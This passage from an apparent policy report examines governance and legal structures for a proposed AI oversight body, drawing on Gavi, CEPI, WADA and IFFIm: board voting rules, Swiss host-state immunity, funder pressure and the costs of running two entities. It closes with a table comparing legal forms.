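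Gavi adopted this form after trying a more complicated one. From 2000 it was an unincorporated partnership of governments, vaccine makers, UN agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and others. A separate American charity held its money, partly so that US companies could deduct their gifts. The partnership's board recommended which national programmes to fund, and the charity's board released the money.

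In November 2006 the two boards decided to review this arrangement. According to WHO's *Global health partnerships* (2008), the arrangement had caused confusion about who was responsible for decisions and raised doubts about each body's accountability, and it was becoming too complex. The boards agreed to merge the two bodies into a Swiss foundation, which took over in 2009.

The WHO had to consider whether a UN agency could safely join a body created under one country's law. It was concerned about liability, its legal immunities, and officials who would owe duties to both organisations. Gavi's statutes deal with all three. The organisations on its board are not liable for its debts and keep their immunities. Their representatives need not support a decision that conflicts with their own organisation's rules, and the board's decisions do not bind those organisations. Similar terms would make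 it easier for governments to join an AI body, but the body would be unable to order them to do anything.

Gavi's *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017) sets out how the board works:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who votes? | 18 representatives of organisations and groups, and nine independent people |
| How many seats do governments have? | Five for donor countries and five for developing countries |
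| How many seats do vaccine makers have? | Two |
| What majority does a decision need? | Two thirds of those voting, if the board cannot reach consensus |
| Who can dismiss a director? | Three quarters of the other directors, but the organisation that sent the director chooses the replacement |
| Who can change the purpose? | All the directors by consensus, under the supervision of a Swiss authority |
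| Where do the assets go if Gavi closes? | To a similar tax-exempt body, never to the founder or members |

If all 27 vote, it takes ten votes to block a decision, so neither the donor governments nor the vaccine makers can block one alone. An AI oversight body could use similar rules but give developers a right to speak without a vote.

Governments may also need to accept fewer seats if they want to protect their own AI industries. CEPI, which funds the development of vaccines against epidemics, lets its investors elect only four of its 12 voting directors, and the board elects the other eight (CEPI, 2023). That makes it hard for funders to take over, though governments may be reluctant to pay for an AI body they cannot control.

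A foundation must qualify for immunity from lawsuits. droit-bilingue.ch's *Host State Act* (2007) lists Switzerland's conditions for granting privileges to an international institution. The institution must have a structure like an intergovernmental organisation's, do work that governments or such organisations usually do, and have international recognition, for example in a policy document adopted by a group of states. According to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI becomes independent international institution under Swiss Host State Act* (2009), Gavi was the first body to gain the status of international institution under the Act. To help meet the recognition condition, the governments founding an AI body should adopt such a policy document along with its statutes.

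Immunity would stop a developer from using the courts to punish the body for an unfavourable report. It could also leave someone harmed by a careless report with no remedy, so the statutes should create an independent panel to hear complaints.

The most likely failure is pressure from a large funder. The United States used to provide about 13% of Gavi's funding. In June 2025 its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said it would stop paying because Gavi ignored safety, but he gave no evidence. KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort* reports that the United States released the money in July 2026, after Gavi committed to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative, although many studies had found no safety problem with it. The United States also insisted that none of its money reach the WHO through Gavi, according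 to Astro Awani's *AS tegas tidak akan salur dana kepada WHO menerusi Gavi* (2026).

A government could put the same pressure on an AI body that was about to criticise that country's leading developer. A treaty would not prevent this, since the United States also gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, a treaty organisation. Contributions fixed for several years, a cap on each state's share and a large reserve would help more.

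Founders can also start with a foundation and add a treaty later. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a Swiss foundation created in 1999. Its founding statutes, as published by the Council of Europe, allowed public authorities and the Olympic Movement up to 16 board members each. WADA's *General Information and Member Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the two sides still fund it equally. A private foundation's code could not bind governments, so in 2005 they adopted a UNESCO convention that commits them to the code's principles.

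### When two entities are better than one

Gavi merged its two main bodies, but it still uses a second entity for borrowing. Gavi's *Governance and legal structures* describes the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British company and registered charity that raises money on the capital markets for Gavi's programmes. Gavi is IFFIm's only member but is not automatically liable for its debts.

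A second entity is worth having when one entity cannot meet two important needs. A developer may need investors who expect profits and a controller who does not. An evaluator may want to keep its tests in a charity while a share company raises money for a commercial product. A body that works in several countries may need a local charity for tax reasons. The IRS recognises Gavi as a charity, for example, so American foundations can easily give to it. But Gavi is organised under Swiss law, and it notes that donations to it are therefore not tax-deductible.

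The extra administration matters most to small organisations. If a second entity costs £50,000 a year in accounts, insurance and legal advice, it takes 10% of a £500,000 budget but only 0.1% of a £50 million one. Entities also tend to remain after they stop being useful. *IFFIm/GFA restructuring* (Brown and Mkanganwi, 2012) reports on Gavi's work to remove an affiliate from IFFIm's structure and proposes that Gavi take over the affiliate's main responsibility.

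Two boards can have conflicts of interest if the same people sit on both, as at OpenAI. If they share nobody, the controlling board may know too little to supervise the other. But combining the boards can create conflicts too. Klabbers explains that conflicts were relatively rare on the old partnership's board, because a separate board of independent people made the funding decisions. Conflicts became more prominent once a single board, which included organisations that could receive money, decided both strategy and funding.

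Disputes over control are easier to prevent than to resolve, so before the second entity starts work, both constitutions should state who appoints each board and which decisions each board may take. A contract between the entities should settle who employs the staff, who owns the name, data and software, and what happens to shared property if they separate.

### The forms against the questions

The table shows the usual position for each form. Founders can change many of these answers in the constitution.

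| Form | Can it raise equity? | Who can dismiss the board? | Main route to capture | Usual income | Who gets the assets when it closes? | Which outsiders can enforce the purpose? | Work across countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Yes | Shareholders, or holders of a special class | Buying votes | Investors and customers | Shareholders | None | Through subsidiaries |
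| UK guarantee company | No | Members | Admitting friendly members | Fees and grants | Members, unless the articles or charity law forbid it | None, unless it is a charity | Through branches or subsidiaries |
| Swiss association | No | Members' meeting | Packing a meeting | Dues and fees | Whoever the statutes name, otherwise a public authority | None | Members can come from any country |
| Swiss foundation | No | Supervisory authority, in serious cases | Choosing successors, or pressure from funders | Endowment and grants | Usually a body with a similar purpose | Supervisory authority | Can qualify for immunities in Switzerland |
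| Delaware purpose trust | No | A court | Choosing successors | Endowment or payments from its founder | Whoever the deed names | The enforcer, if an outsider | Some countries may not recognise it |
| US charity without members | No | Outside electors if the bylaws name them, otherwise a court | Choosing successors, or pressure from funders | Gifts, grants and fees | Another charity | State attorney general | Foreign donors may get no tax relief |
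| Treaty organisation | No | Usually the member states | Pressure from powerful states | Contributions from states | Whoever the treaty names or the member states choose | Usually none, because of immunity | Can bind the states that join |
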